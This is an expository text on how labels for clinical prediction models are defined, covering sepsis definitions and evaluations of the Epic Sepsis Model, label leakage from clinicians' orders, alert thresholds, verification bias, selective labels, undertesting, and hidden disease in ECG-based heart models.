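Sepsis is a dangerous condition in which the body's response to an infection damages its own organs. Dutta, McMurry and colleagues (2026), in *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions*, put the number of adult hospital stays for sepsis in the United States at about 1.7 million a year, and they cite evidence linking each hour of delay in treatment to a 4% rise in mortality. An alert that came a few hours before doctors recognized the condition could save lives. To build one, developers need to know which past patients had sepsis and when it began. The planners of the liver scheme could look up in a registry whether and when a patient had died, but developers of sepsis alerts have to infer both facts from entries that staff made for other reasons.

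### Why there is no single test

To diagnose sepsis, a doctor has to judge that the patient has an infection, that organs are failing and that the infection is the cause. Laboratory tests help with the first two, though a blood culture takes a day or more to grow and can stay negative in someone who is clearly infected. No test can show whether the infection caused the organ failure. Failing kidneys, for example, could also come from an old disease or a recent operation. Karandeep Singh, who evaluated one of these alerts, says in the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed* that doctors can be certain of sepsis afterwards but often not while it is unfolding.

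Professional bodies and government agencies have written rules for identifying sepsis in patient records, each for its own purpose. Some developers have used hospital billing codes instead.

| Definition | Purpose | Who has sepsis | When it begins |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sepsis-3, an international consensus from 2016 | Predicting which patients with a suspected infection will do badly; now common in research | Patients with a culture and antibiotics close together, plus a rise of at least 2 points in SOFA, a score of organ failure | Open to interpretation: the suspicion of infection, the organ failure, or whichever came first |
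| SEP-1, from the US Medicare programme | Reporting the quality of hospitals' sepsis care | Patients with at least two signs of inflammation, such as fever and a fast pulse, plus organ dysfunction | When the patient has met both conditions |
| Adult Sepsis Event, from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) | Tracking sepsis across the population | Patients with a culture, a sustained course of antibiotics and organ dysfunction | The first of these events, or the moment the patient meets the whole definition |
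| Billing codes | Paying hospitals | Patients with a sepsis code on the bill | The code has no time, so developers must supply one |

Much of the disagreement arises because the definitions serve different purposes. The CDC wants to count cases consistently, so it requires sustained antibiotics, which excludes patients whose doctors suspected an infection and then changed their minds. Sepsis-3 includes many of those patients. Using a review of medical records as the reference, Dutta and colleagues report that the Sepsis-3 infection criteria identify more true infections than the CDC's but also flag more patients without one. The researchers who use SEP-1 apply a simplified, computable version that differs from the official quality measure.

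Dutta and colleagues applied the three clinical definitions to the same 198,494 hospital visits and stays at Mass General Brigham, a health system in Massachusetts. Sepsis-3 found 5,832 cases, the Adult Sepsis Event 3,881 and SEP-1 2,366. The definitions differed most over people who went home from the emergency department. Sepsis-3 counted 374 of them as septic and the Adult Sepsis Event counted six, probably because hardly anyone who goes home has a long course of antibiotics in the hospital's records. The median time from arrival to onset ranged from 1.7 hours under the Adult Sepsis Event to 5.8 hours under SEP-1, so an alert four hours after arrival could come after onset under the first definition but before it under the second.

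### The first Epic Sepsis Model

Epic Systems sells electronic record software to many American hospitals, which could switch on a sepsis alert within it. Epic developed the first version of the Epic Sepsis Model on about 405,000 patient visits or stays. According to Healthcare Innovation's *Sparking Debate, Researchers Question Validity of Epic's Sepsis Prediction Model*, these came from three health systems between 2013 and 2015. The model gives each patient a score from 0 to 100 and updates it throughout the stay.

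Epic labelled patients as having sepsis if hospitals had billed them as sepsis cases, and set the onset at the time a clinician intervened, for example by ordering antibiotics or laboratory work. These data were convenient because every hospital has billing codes and the software records the exact time of each order. But hospitals and departments bill differently, and clinicians sometimes recognise sepsis late. The label included only sepsis that clinicians had noticed, dated from when they acted, even though the alert was meant to catch sepsis before anyone noticed it. If a woman becomes septic at noon and her doctor first orders antibiotics at eight in the evening, an alert at seven counts as an hour early, although she has been ill for seven hours.

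Epic reported an AUROC of 0.76 to 0.83 for its sepsis model. Singh and other researchers at Michigan then tested the model on 38,455 hospitalisations from December 2018 to October 2019. They counted patients as septic if they met the CDC's criteria, or if they had a relevant diagnosis code together with signs of inflammation and organ dysfunction. Under this definition, the AUROC was 0.63. At a threshold of 6, the model triggered alerts in 6,971 hospitalisations, or 18%, and missed 1,709 of the 2,552 cases of sepsis.

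Singh attributed the gap to different definitions of sepsis and its onset, and did not accuse Epic of miscalculating. A separate evaluation by Cull and colleagues supports this explanation. They identified sepsis by billing codes, as Epic had, and found an AUROC of 0.83, at the top of the company's range. But they studied different patients, so the definition may not explain the whole gap.

The researchers and Epic both cited the same 183 septic patients, whom the model flagged and who had not received antibiotics before onset or within three hours after it. The researchers noted that they were only 7% of all sepsis cases. In Jercich's *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power*, Epic replies that staff might otherwise have missed these patients. The fairest comparison is with everyone whose antibiotics came late. According to Healthcare Innovation, 60% of the patients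 the model missed still received timely antibiotics, which leaves roughly 680 who had neither an alert nor prompt treatment. Adding the 183 gives about 860 patients whom an early warning might have helped, and the model flagged around a fifth of them.

A model with a low AUROC could still prompt staff to act sooner. Epic (2021) cited an independent study in which its warning system led to faster antibiotics and better patient outcomes. Cull and colleagues compared periods before and after their alert began and found that the odds of dying in hospital from sepsis were 44% lower afterward. Dutta and colleagues are cautious about that result because it depends on billing codes. If an alert makes staff look harder for sepsis and record milder cases, the death rate among patients coded as having sepsis will fall even if treatment hasn't improved.

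### Testing the model before doctors act

The 2021 study compared each score with the time a patient met the definition of sepsis. By then a doctor may have been treating the patient for hours. In *Evaluation of Sepsis Prediction Models before Onset of Treatment* (2024), Kamran, Tjandra and colleagues therefore looked for the first sign that staff suspected sepsis, using orders for antibiotics, intravenous fluids, blood cultures or tests for lactate, which can rise in the blood during sepsis. Their data covered 77,582 hospitalisations at Michigan, 3,766 of them with sepsis. They took the highest score from each hospitalisation up to a chosen moment, then repeated this for other moments.

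| Scores included | AUROC | Positive predictive value | Sensitivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| All scores up to discharge | 0.87 | 16% | 79% |
| Only those before the patient met the sepsis criteria | 0.62 | 8% | 38% |
| Only those before any of the orders as well | 0.47 | 5% | 20% |

The model and the hospital were the same throughout. Before the first order, the model was no better than guessing at predicting which patients would develop sepsis. Orders came before patients met the criteria in 84.8% of sepsis cases, so the last row describes the usual situation. Medicare's quality measure probably contributes to this pattern, since it encourages hospitals to treat early.

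A model can look accurate by repeating what staff already suspect. Imagine that at two o'clock a nurse finds a man confused after an operation. The doctor suspects sepsis and orders a lactate test, cultures and antibiotics. The first Epic model used antibiotics as an input, so his score rises and an alert appears at half past two. His test results meet the definition of sepsis at four. A conventional evaluation counts the alert as a correct warning given an hour and a half in advance, but the doctor had acted before it appeared. Kamran and colleagues call this label leakage, because information closely tied to the label has entered the inputs. In the University of Michigan's *Widely used AI tool for early sepsis detection*, their colleague Jenna Wiens suggests that the data encodes clinicians' suspicion, "perhaps unintentionally".

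The type of order mattered. The AUROC fell to 0.53 when only scores from before a blood culture order were counted, but barely changed (0.61) when the cutoff was the first order for fluids. Kamran and colleagues think this is because doctors tend to order cultures when they strongly suspect that a patient will develop sepsis. They also cite Burgin and colleagues, who found that the model did not shorten the time to antibiotics.

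The drop was only partly due to leakage, because cutting off the data earlier also leaves a model with less information. The median number of orders in the record was 22 at the first sign of treatment and 79 when patients met the criteria. To separate the two effects, Kamran and colleagues built a simple model from vital signs, nursing scores, demographics and past visits, without using orders. Its AUROC fell from 0.60 to 0.51, while Epic's fell from 0.62 to 0.47. If the simple model's loss of 0.09 is a fair estimate of the effect of having earlier, sparser data, that effect explains more than half of Epic's loss of 0.15.

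Using the highest score may also have exaggerated the fall. The model produced a score every 20 minutes, so a patient who met the criteria after the median of five hours had about 15 scores by then. A patient without sepsis who stayed for the median of 86 hours could have had more than 250, and therefore many more chances of a high score. This may be why the AUROC was below 0.5.

Clinicians' orders are sometimes useful inputs. If an alert goes to a specialist team elsewhere in the hospital, the team doesn't yet know that the ward doctor suspects sepsis, and a model that uses the doctor's orders to detect that suspicion could help them decide which patients to visit. The same information is much less useful to the doctor who placed the order. Developers therefore need to know who will receive the alert before they choose its inputs or decide which predictions to test.

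### Version 2

Epic began work on a new model in February 2021, four months before the Michigan study appeared, and released it to customers in August 2022. In *Epic overhauls sepsis algorithm* (Becker's Hospital Review, 2022), the company says that sepsis has no "single, universally accepted definition" and that Sepsis-3 did not exist when it developed its first model. The new model, version 2, uses Sepsis-3 as its label. It is also a more flexible type of model, and each health system can retrain it on its own patients.

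Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026), in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, tested the updated model in 227,091 encounters at four health systems. Two of the team, Wong and Singh, had worked on the critical 2021 study. This time the team also measured how well the model performed before clinicians first ordered antibiotics, a lactate test or a culture. The last two columns use the score threshold at which the model caught 60% of sepsis cases.

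| Health system | AUROC before Sepsis-3 onset | AUROC before clinicians' orders | Score needed to catch 60% | Positive predictive value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| University of Michigan | 0.82 | 0.80 | 14 | 13% |
| Oregon Health & Science University | 0.85 | 0.82 | 29 | 26% |
| Emory Healthcare | 0.90 | 0.89 | 37 | 25% |
| MetroHealth | 0.92 | 0.90 | 35 | 20% |

Version 2 could still identify sepsis before clinicians acted, which version 1 had not done at Michigan. When it correctly flagged a patient, the median time from alert to first order ranged from 1.4 to 7.1 hours. It also outperformed version 1 on the same patients at every site, where version 1's AUROC ranged from 0.65 to 0.84. Some of that advantage may come from the label, because Epic trained only version 2 to predict Sepsis-3.

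Most alerts were still false, however, and the results leave out some patients. The model gives unreliable scores in the first hour if there is no blood count, so Wong and colleagues excluded patients who became septic in that hour without one. These patients made up 30% of sepsis cases at Michigan. The definition also excludes anyone whom staff did not both test and treat for an infection. Because the alerts were live, they may have prompted some of the cultures and antibiotics that counted towards Sepsis-3, though the recorded rate of sepsis did not change after the switch.

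At Mass General Brigham, Dutta and colleagues avoided that last problem by running version 2 silently, so that no clinician saw the scores. They had trained it on their own patients using Sepsis-3, and then tested it against each definition:

- Its AUROC was 0.94 for SEP-1, 0.89 for Sepsis-3 and 0.85 for the Adult Sepsis Event.
- At thresholds chosen to balance sensitivity and specificity, its positive predictive value was 6.8% for SEP-1, 11.4% for Sepsis-3 and 5.9% for the Adult Sepsis Event.

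The model had its highest AUROC when predicting SEP-1, but its alerts were most often correct under Sepsis-3. One reason is that more than twice as many patients meet the Sepsis-3 definition as meet SEP-1, so an alert is more likely to be correct.

Dutta and colleagues also excluded predictions made after clinicians' orders. Excluding those made after the first order for blood cultures or intravenous antibiotics slightly reduced performance for SEP-1 but not for the other definitions. Excluding those made after the first lactate order reduced the AUROC for Sepsis-3 to 0.75. Dutta and colleagues conclude that performance before clinical recognition did not deteriorate significantly, which is hard to reconcile with the lactate result. But a measure that summarises positive predictive value across thresholds improved from 0.24 to 0.38 after the same exclusion, so the exclusion may have changed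 which patients were compared. Leakage seems to be a much smaller problem in version 2 than in version 1, but the lactate result is a reason for hospitals to check for it themselves.

The high AUROCs are also partly due to easy cases. In 68% of the encounters at Mass General Brigham, the patient went home from the emergency department, and very few of those patients had sepsis. The new model's AUROC was lower among patients admitted from the emergency department (0.75 for Sepsis-3 and 0.69 for the Adult Sepsis Event), and these are the patients for whom doctors would most want help. Kamran and colleagues studied only inpatients, so their figures for version 1 are not directly comparable with the headline figures for version 2.

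Another choice is whether to test the model once per patient or once per prediction. Tuttle, Maas and colleagues (2026) did both in *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis*. They tested version 2, without local training, on 31,951 hospitalisations in the Boston area. The first test used the highest score in the eight hours before onset for patients with sepsis, and the highest score of the whole stay for everyone else. The AUROC was 0.86, with six false alerts for each true one. In the second test, they checked at every hour whether sepsis followed within the next eight. The AUROC fell to 0.62, with 24 false alerts for each true one. The first test selects a septic patient's score using the time sepsis began, which a nurse on the ward doesn't know when an alert appears. It also leaves out the patient's earlier false alarms. Tuttle and colleagues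 argue that, for these reasons, it overstates the model's performance.

The older model's results still matter to many patients because more than 100 health care organisations were still using version 1 in August 2025, according to Wong and colleagues. They found that 95 were using version 2. TechTarget's *Epic clinical decision support tools show modest performance* reports a meta-analysis with an average AUROC of 0.65 for the Epic Sepsis Model. Epic replied that most of the studies had tested its first-generation models.

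### Deciding when sepsis begins

Studies that use Sepsis-3 can still differ on when sepsis begins. Three papers published in 2026 evaluated the same product. Dutta and colleagues date onset from the first culture or antibiotic, while Wong and colleagues date it from when the patient has met all the criteria. Tuttle and colleagues also call their definition Sepsis-3 but measure organ failure with a shorter bedside version of the SOFA score.

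*Subtle variation in sepsis-III definitions markedly influences predictive performance* (2024) measured how much the onset time matters. Cohen, Foster and colleagues used MIMIC-III, a public database of intensive care patients at a Boston hospital, and set the onset at the suspicion of infection, the organ failure, or whichever came first. Between 867 and 2,178 admissions had sepsis, depending on the definition. For each onset time, they trained three types of model to predict sepsis six hours ahead.

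The best model, built from decision trees, had an AUROC of 0.869 when sepsis onset was defined as the suspicion of infection, 0.832 when it was defined as the start of organ failure, and 0.829 when it was defined as the earlier of the two. The weakest, a survival model, scored 0.844, 0.799 and 0.780. The weakest model therefore scored higher under the easiest definition than the best model did under the hardest. Overall, changing the definition of onset moved the AUROC by up to 6 percentage points, and changing the model moved it by 1 to 5.

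Much of this effect came from changes in which patients were tested. Cohen and colleagues excluded anyone who became septic within four hours of entering intensive care, so each choice of onset time excluded different people. When they excluded the same patients throughout, the onset time changed any one model's AUROC by only about 2 points, less than the difference between the best and weakest models. The choice still matters in practice, because a team that picks an onset time will normally also apply the exclusions that follow from it.

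### How many false alerts are worth one true one

In the 2021 study, 843 of the 6,971 alerts were correct, about 12%, so there were roughly seven false alerts for each correct one. Epic objected that the researchers had picked a low threshold in a "hypothetical configuration". It argued that a low threshold suits a rapid response team that wants to assess many patients, while ward doctors and nurses need a higher one. But Michigan did use a threshold of 6 for its alerts, and according to Kamran and colleagues, Epic itself recommended 5 to 8. Epic was right, though, that the best threshold depends on who receives the alert and what they do next.

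The rule for the clinic's phone calls applies here too. If B is the benefit of acting on a true alert and H the harm of acting on a false one, staff should act when a patient's risk of sepsis is above H / (H + B). For a hospital that thinks one true alert makes up for ten false ones, this threshold is 1/11, or about 9%. H is small when a false alert only leads a nurse to take a quick look at the patient. It is larger when the alert leads to unnecessary antibiotics or takes staff away from someone sicker. The hospital has to decide how these harms compare with the harm of treating sepsis late.

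A target for positive predictive value contains the same judgment. Kamran and colleagues cite earlier work suggesting that 60% might be a sensible balance between alert fatigue and better decisions. If the benefits of alerts only equal their harms when 60% are correct, then a false alert does one and a half times as much harm as a true alert does good. That ratio makes more sense if frequent false alerts teach staff to ignore the true ones than if the only harm is an unnecessary check on a patient. In Dutta and colleagues' data, version 2's positive predictive value stayed below 50% at every threshold.

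The 12% at Michigan is an average over all alerts, from patients with very high scores to those who only just reached 6. The hospital can use it to judge whether the alerts as a whole do more good than harm, but not whether 6 is the right threshold. To judge the threshold, it needs the percentage for the marginal alerts, the ones it would gain by lowering the threshold or lose by raising it. Dutta and colleagues' percentages for Sepsis-3 allow a rough calculation of that figure.

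| Threshold | Encounters flagged | With sepsis | Positive predictive value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Higher, catching 60% of cases | 17,500 | 3,500 | 20% |
| Lower (a score of 9), catching 82% | 42,100 | 4,800 | 11.4% |
| Added by the lower threshold | 24,600 | 1,300 | 5.3% |

The lower threshold produces about eight false alerts for each true one, but among the alerts it adds, the ratio is about 18 to one. If the hospital thinks one true alert is worth ten false ones, about 9% of alerts must be true to justify sending them. Only 5.3% of the added alerts are true, although the lower threshold's overall rate of 11.4% meets the requirement. At 10 points for each true alert and minus 1 for each false one, the higher threshold earns 21,000 points and the lower one 10,700, so the added alerts cancel about half the benefit. A hospital that thought one true alert was worth 30 false ones would prefer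 the lower threshold. The 5.3% is also an average, and patients who only just score 9 probably have an even lower risk.

Dutta and colleagues used decision curve analysis to compare the benefits and harms of alerts across a range of risk thresholds. Version 2 was beneficial only at low thresholds, which suit hospitals that consider a false alert a minor harm. Hospitals cannot enter a risk threshold directly into the software because its scores are not probabilities. A score of 60 does not mean a 60% risk, and the score cutoffs that caught 60% of cases in Wong and colleagues' study ranged from 14 to 37. Each hospital has to work out from its own patients what risk a score represents.

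These calculations assume that every true alert is equally useful, but an alert about a patient already on antibiotics brings little benefit. If only the 183 Michigan patients whose antibiotics were late could benefit, there were 37 other alerts for each useful one. Epic said the model's purpose was to find patients whom staff would otherwise miss, and by that standard 37 to 1 is a better guide to its value than 7 to 1.

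Hospitals often mute further alerts for a while after the first to reduce the burden. Wong and colleagues found that an eight-hour pause greatly reduced the number of alerts but did not make them much more accurate. When Tuttle and colleagues simulated the same pause, the AUROC for individual predictions fell from 0.62 to 0.53. They suspect that patients who became septic had often set off a false alarm earlier in their stay, and that the pause after it silenced the correct alert.

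## Labels that exist only for patients who were tested

Under Sepsis-3, a patient whose infection nobody suspected counts in the data as not having sepsis. The same happens with any disease that doctors confirm by a test. The diagnosis enters the record only if someone ordered the test, so a patient with no recorded diagnosis may be healthy, or sick but untested.

Developers can drop the untested patients, but then the training data contain no examples of most of the people the model will score. They can instead label all the untested patients as healthy, but *Representational Veracity in Data Science Health Research* points out that this label may mean only that a patient wasn't tested. The team on the coeliac disease project found no way around this and gave up.

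### From verification bias to selective labels

Medical statisticians encountered this problem long before machine learning. Researchers measure how well an exercise stress test detects coronary artery disease by comparing it with angiography, in which a doctor threads a thin tube towards the heart and injects dye to show narrowed arteries on an X-ray. Angiography carries some risk, so doctors order it mostly for people with a positive stress test. Studies that count only the people who had both tests have verification bias. *Bayesian Methods for Medical Test Accuracy* cites a review that found this bias in 31 of 33 diagnostic studies of coronary artery disease.

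Suppose 1,000 people take the stress test and 100 of them have the disease. The test is positive in 70 of those 100 and in 90 of the other 900, so its sensitivity is 70% and its specificity 90%. Doctors send all 160 people with a positive result for angiography, but only a random tenth of the 840 with a negative one. Those 84 people include 3 with the disease and 81 without. Researchers who count only the people who had angiography will calculate a sensitivity of 70 out of 73, or 96%, and a specificity of 81 out of 171, or 47%. *Diagnostic Accuracy Studies in Radiology* describes the same pattern, with sensitivity too high and specificity too low.

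*Adjusting for verification bias in diagnostic accuracy measures* explains a correction that Colin Begg and Robert Greenes published in 1983. It takes the proportion of patients found to have the disease among those doctors checked and applies it to those they didn't. Here 3 out of 84 becomes 30 out of 840, and the sensitivity returns to 70%. But the simple version works only if doctors chose whom to check by the test result alone. *Verification problems in diagnostic accuracy studies* warns that other reasons for referral distort the predictive values the correction relies on. If doctors picked the 84 because they had worse chest pain, the method will overestimate disease in the rest. *Statistical methods to correct for verification bias in diagnostic studies are inadequate* adds that the correction is unreliable when a test misses few cases. The 70% estimate depends on just three diseased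 people among the 84. If chance had put one there instead, the corrected sensitivity would have been 88%, and with six it would have been 54%.

In *The Selective Labels Problem*, Lakkaraju, Kleinberg and colleagues (2017) brought the issue into machine learning with the example of bail, where a court learns whether a defendant would return for trial only if the judge releases that defendant. Their method, contraction, relies on some judges being more lenient than others. In a hospital, researchers would start with the doctor who orders the most tests and use the model to cancel tests for that doctor's lowest-risk patients until the number of tests matched a stricter colleague's. They would then compare how many cases the remaining tests and the colleague's tests found. This requires doctors who see similar patients but differ in how readily they test, and it can't evaluate a model on patients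 whom no doctor would have tested. *Learning Under Treatment-Induced Label Indeterminacy with Expert Annotations of Counterfactual Outcomes* (2026) makes the related point that such methods do not supply the true outcome for patients in whom nobody observed it.

### Unequal testing

Suppose two groups of 1,000 people each have 100 cases of a disease. Doctors test 80 of the sick people in the first group and 50 in the second. A developer who labels everyone else as healthy will record disease rates of 8% and 5%, and a model trained on those labels may treat the second group as being at lower risk. Unlike the cost label, this label is for the right condition, but it misses more cases in the second group.

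Chang, Sjoding and Wiens (2022), in *Disparate Censorship & Undertesting*, distinguish disparate censorship from undertesting. Disparate censorship means doctors test one group more often than another, which may be reasonable if the group tested less is healthier. Undertesting means they test one group less often than another at the same level of risk. Doctors can therefore undertest a sicker group even when they test both groups at the same rate.

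Undertesting does not always make a model rank one group's patients less accurately than another's. Chang and colleagues show that no gap should appear if the groups have the same distribution of inputs and the same link between inputs and disease, because the model then has no way to distinguish them. In their simulations, the gap grew when doctors undertested the higher-risk group, which has more cases to miss, but the difference in AUROC was at most 0.01 when they undertested the lower-risk group. A gap also appeared when the disease looked different in the two groups, as heart attacks can in women and men, and doctors did not adapt their testing.

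The theory assumes that doctors test everyone above a fixed level of suspicion, and nobody knows how closely real doctors follow that rule. The theory also covers only how well a model ranks patients. If doctors miss half the cases in both groups, a model might still rank patients correctly but estimate everyone's risk at about half its true value. A hospital that intervenes only when estimated risk is above a threshold would then reach too few people in both groups.

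*Racial differences in laboratory testing as a potential mechanism for bias* (Chang, Nuppnau and colleagues, 2024) compared how often Black and White emergency patients were tested, after matching them by age, sex, main complaint and triage score, a nurse's rating of urgency. At a Boston hospital, White patients were more likely than Black patients to have a blood count (63.0% versus 61.3%) and a blood culture (10.3% versus 9.5%), but less likely to have a test for troponin, a protein that leaks from damaged heart muscle (17.2% versus 19.3%). Results at the University of Michigan were similar.

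These gaps are small. Before matching, the gap in blood count testing in Boston was 9.1 percentage points, so most of it reflected differences in the characteristics used for matching. But Black patients still had about 8% fewer cultures, and a patient without a culture cannot meet the Sepsis-3 definition. The study could not examine why doctors ordered the tests, so it does not show how many infections they missed.

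### Disease that the ECG cannot show

Acute coronary syndrome is a sudden reduction in the blood supply to the heart muscle. It includes heart attacks, which damage the muscle, and unstable angina, which causes no damage that a troponin test can detect. Emergency doctors look for it using symptoms, blood tests and an electrocardiogram (ECG), which records the heart's electrical activity. Obermeyer (2023) writes in *Diagnosing Physician Error with Machine Learning* that up to 90% of tests for the syndrome are wasted, while missed heart attacks remain a leading cause of malpractice claims. He proposes using AI to move tests from low-risk patients to high-risk patients whom doctors now leave untested. Such a model has to work on people whom doctors would not have tested.

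Schubert, Håkansson and Obermeyer (2026), in *Target Recoverability under Selective Labels*, describe how such a model can rank higher-risk patients below lower-risk ones. Suppose the disease has a visible form, which changes the ECG, and a hidden form, which does not. The hidden form affects the same share of patients, h, whatever their ECG looks like, so among all patients the ECG contains no information about it.

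Doctors also consider things the model does not receive, such as severe chest pain. For patients with a given ECG x, let a(x) be the chance that doctors test someone with hidden disease, and b(x) the chance that they test someone without it. By Bayes' rule, which updates the odds of a disease in light of new evidence, the odds of hidden disease are

among tested patients: h/(1 − h) × a(x)/b(x)

among untested patients: h/(1 − h) × (1 − a(x))/(1 − b(x))

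If a normal ECG reassures doctors, they seldom test these patients without some other reason for concern, so b(x) is small and a(x)/b(x) is large. Hidden disease is therefore common among tested patients with normal ECGs.

Suppose 1,000 patients have a normal ECG and 1,000 have an abnormal one. Hidden disease affects 100 patients in each group. Visible disease affects another 20 in the normal group and 200 in the abnormal group. In the normal group, doctors test 80% of the patients with hidden disease and 5% of the others. In the abnormal group, they test 90% of the patients with hidden disease and 80% of the others.

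| | Normal ECG | Abnormal ECG |
|---|---|---|
| Tested patients | 125 | 810 |
| Hidden disease among them | 80 | 90 |
| Visible disease among them | 1 | 160 |
| **Share of tested patients with either form** | **65%** | **31%** |
| Untested patients | 875 | 190 |
| Hidden disease among them | 20 | 10 |
| Visible disease among them | 19 | 40 |
| **Share of untested patients with either form** | **4.5%** | **26%** |

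The odds of hidden disease start at 1 to 9 in both groups. Among patients with a normal ECG, being tested multiplies the odds by 0.80/0.05, or 16, which raises the probability of disease from 10% to 64%. Among patients with an abnormal ECG, it multiplies the odds by 0.90/0.80, which raises the probability to only 11%. A model trained on the tested patients, with either form as the label, will therefore assign higher risk to a normal ECG. This ranking is correct for tested patients, among whom the model's AUROC is 0.59, but its AUROC among untested patients is 0.29, far worse than the 0.5 expected from guessing.

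If the developers use only visible disease as the label, the rates among tested patients are in the right order, at under 1% for a normal ECG and 20% for an abnormal one.

Schubert and colleagues ran a more detailed simulation in which hidden disease made up 70% of cases. As testing moved from random to fully targeted, the AUROC among untested patients fell to 0.38. Too little data or poor training could not explain the drop, because they calculated the scores from the known probabilities. With fully targeted testing, the AUROC fell below 0.5 once hidden disease made up about 35 to 40% of cases. Neither selective testing nor hidden disease alone pushed it below 0.5.

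They also tried a standard correction, which gives more weight to tested patients who resemble untested ones. The AUROC stayed at 0.38 when they based the weights on the ECG alone, but rose to 0.64 when the weights also reflected the clinical signs that had prompted testing. A real hospital's data may not include those signs.

### Results from two hospitals

The first experiment used emergency department records from an urban academic hospital. Doctors had catheterised patients in 2,437 visits and had ordered neither catheterisation nor a stress test in another 65,854. Schubert and colleagues call the patients in the second group untested. They took three models that other researchers had trained on ECGs and trained them further on the catheterised patients. The label, a proxy for acute coronary syndrome, was whether doctors had placed a stent or performed bypass surgery within ten days.

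Untested patients had no such label, so the researchers used major adverse cardiovascular events within 30 days, a group of serious outcomes that can follow a missed case.

The second experiment compared labels for different forms of the syndrome. It used ECGs from 18,909 patients in Chongqing, China, who had all been given angiography. Schubert and colleagues trained a separate model for each label and tested it on patients from the first hospital.

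| Label used in training | AUROC for a stent or bypass, catheterised patients | AUROC for 30-day events, untested patients |
|---|---|---|
| Stent or bypass (three models) | 0.740–0.770 | 0.381–0.478 |
| Any acute coronary syndrome | 0.687 | 0.517 |
| Heart attack with a blocked artery (OMI) | 0.636 | 0.709 |
| Heart attack with a characteristic ECG change (STEMI) | 0.638 | 0.693 |
| Heart attack without that change (NSTEMI) | 0.626 | 0.680 |
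| Unstable angina | 0.486 | 0.310 |

A hospital that compared the Chongqing models on catheterised patients would choose the one trained on any acute coronary syndrome. Among untested patients, that model was little better than guessing. It gave both its highest and lowest scores to patients at elevated risk, which suggests that it had combined real signs of heart attack with the false association from testing. The model for blocked arteries did much better, with the rate of events rising from 2.7% in the lowest tenth of its scores to 30.5% in the highest. For the unstable angina model, the rate fell from 34.3% in the lowest tenth to 5.7% in the highest.

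The result for NSTEMI fits the theory less well. Patients with this kind of heart attack can have a normal ECG, yet the model still had an AUROC of 0.680. How visible a condition is on an ECG seems to be a matter of degree. On new patients in Chongqing, the ECG models detected their target conditions with an AUROC of 0.908 for STEMI, 0.737 for NSTEMI and 0.618 for unstable angina.

The substitute outcome is the main weakness of the evidence. Many missed cases lead to no event within 30 days, and many events have other causes. Of the untested visits, 12.7% were followed by an event and 4.6% by death. Some of these patients may have been too ill for catheterisation. Frail patients with very abnormal ECGs might be unlikely to get a stent and likely to die, which would push the AUROC below 0.5 even if no cases were missed. Schubert and colleagues found similar results for deaths alone, but this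 does not rule out that explanation.

A more useful comparison is between the two patient groups on the same outcome. For 30-day events, the unstable angina model had an AUROC of 0.402 among catheterised patients and 0.310 among untested ones, so it ranked patients the wrong way round even among those who were tested. This is possibly because its training data appear to have counted heart attack patients as negatives for unstable angina, which would teach it to give low scores to ECGs that show a heart attack. The simulation proves that selective testing can reverse a ranking, but the hospital data do not show how much of this reversal it caused.

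### Choosing a broad or a narrow disease label

In his 2023 slides, Obermeyer treats the definition of acute coronary syndrome as a question about data, and asks whether the model predicts troponin or a change on the ECG. The choice is also a value judgment, because a narrow label leaves out some sick people. A model that predicts blocked arteries would correctly give a low score to a woman with unstable angina and a normal ECG, but she still needs care.

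How much this matters depends on what staff do with the score. She is no worse off than before if they use high scores to order extra tests, but if they use low scores to cancel tests, she may lose the test her symptoms would have prompted. In the numerical example, cancelling every test for patients with a normal ECG would avoid 44 unnecessary tests but miss 81 diagnoses, 80 of them of hidden disease. Using a narrow label to add tests is easier to defend than using it to withhold them, and staff need to know which conditions the label omits.

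Schubert and colleagues suggest that the same problem could affect breast screening. Ductal carcinoma in situ, an early cancer confined to the milk ducts, often shows up on a mammogram as specks of calcium, whereas invasive lobular carcinoma can be invisible. A developer who keeps only the visible cancers may get a more reliable model, but it will mainly detect the less dangerous of the two.

Developers can keep the broad label if they add inputs, such as symptoms and blood tests, that reveal the hidden cases. Someone then has to record these inputs for every patient, including those who do not seem ill. A doctor's impression of how sick a person looks is also hard to put in a database.

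### Learning about untested patients

Narrowing the label takes little extra work if the records already distinguish the forms of the disease, as they did in Chongqing. Otherwise specialists have to review old cases. The scores also understate the total risk, because they exclude hidden disease. In the simulation, the narrow label ranked patients as well as the ideal weighting did, but its probabilities were less accurate.

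The most direct remedy is to test a random sample of the people whom doctors would normally not test. This is fairly easy to justify for a blood test, but much harder for a catheter in the heart. In the numerical example, catheterising 200 of the untested patients with normal ECGs would find about nine cases, and the other 191 or so would undergo the procedure without having the disease. A smaller sample would spare some of them but make the estimate less certain.

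*Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency* (De-Arteaga, Dubrawski and Chouldechova, 2018) proposes using experts' decisions as labels where experts consistently make the same decision about similar patients. This requires no extra testing and adds no risk for patients, but if all the doctors overlook the same signs, the model will learn the same mistake.

Researchers can also follow untested patients and see who becomes ill. *Challenges in diagnostic accuracy studies in primary care* describes a study of children with possible inflammatory bowel disease, in which researchers followed low-risk children for a year because they considered endoscopy unethical for them. Some cases may take longer than a year to appear. Mild disease may also get worse during that year, and follow-up would then find cases that an endoscopy at the start would have missed. *Artificial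 Intelligence for Thyroid Nodule Diagnosis* recommends follow-up for lumps that surgeons do not remove, since labels based on surgery leave out most patients.

Follow-up takes time and money, and people who move away or stop attending drop out of the data. During follow-up, patients may also start a treatment that prevents the outcome the researchers are waiting for.

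## Outcomes already changed by treatment

A hospital could test and follow up every patient and still misjudge who was in danger, because treatment changes the recorded outcomes. The best-known example dates from 1995, when Rich Caruana, then a graduate student at Carnegie Mellon University, was on a team building models to help doctors decide whether to admit pneumonia patients or treat them as outpatients. *Target specification bias, counterfactual prediction, and algorithmic fairness in healthcare* (Tal, 2023) describes the case. Caruana trained a neural network, a type of model whose reasoning is hard to inspect, to predict which patients would die, and it reached an AUROC of 0.86. Another program learned from the same data but produced rules that people could read, including one that asthma lowers a pneumonia patient's risk of death.

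The doctors on the project could explain why the model rated pneumonia patients with asthma as lower risk. Pneumonia is dangerous for people with asthma, so doctors often sent these patients straight to intensive care, where aggressive treatment brought their death rate below the average for pneumonia. The team caught the error before anyone used the model on patients. Otherwise a hospital might have sent asthma patients home because earlier patients like them had survived in intensive care.

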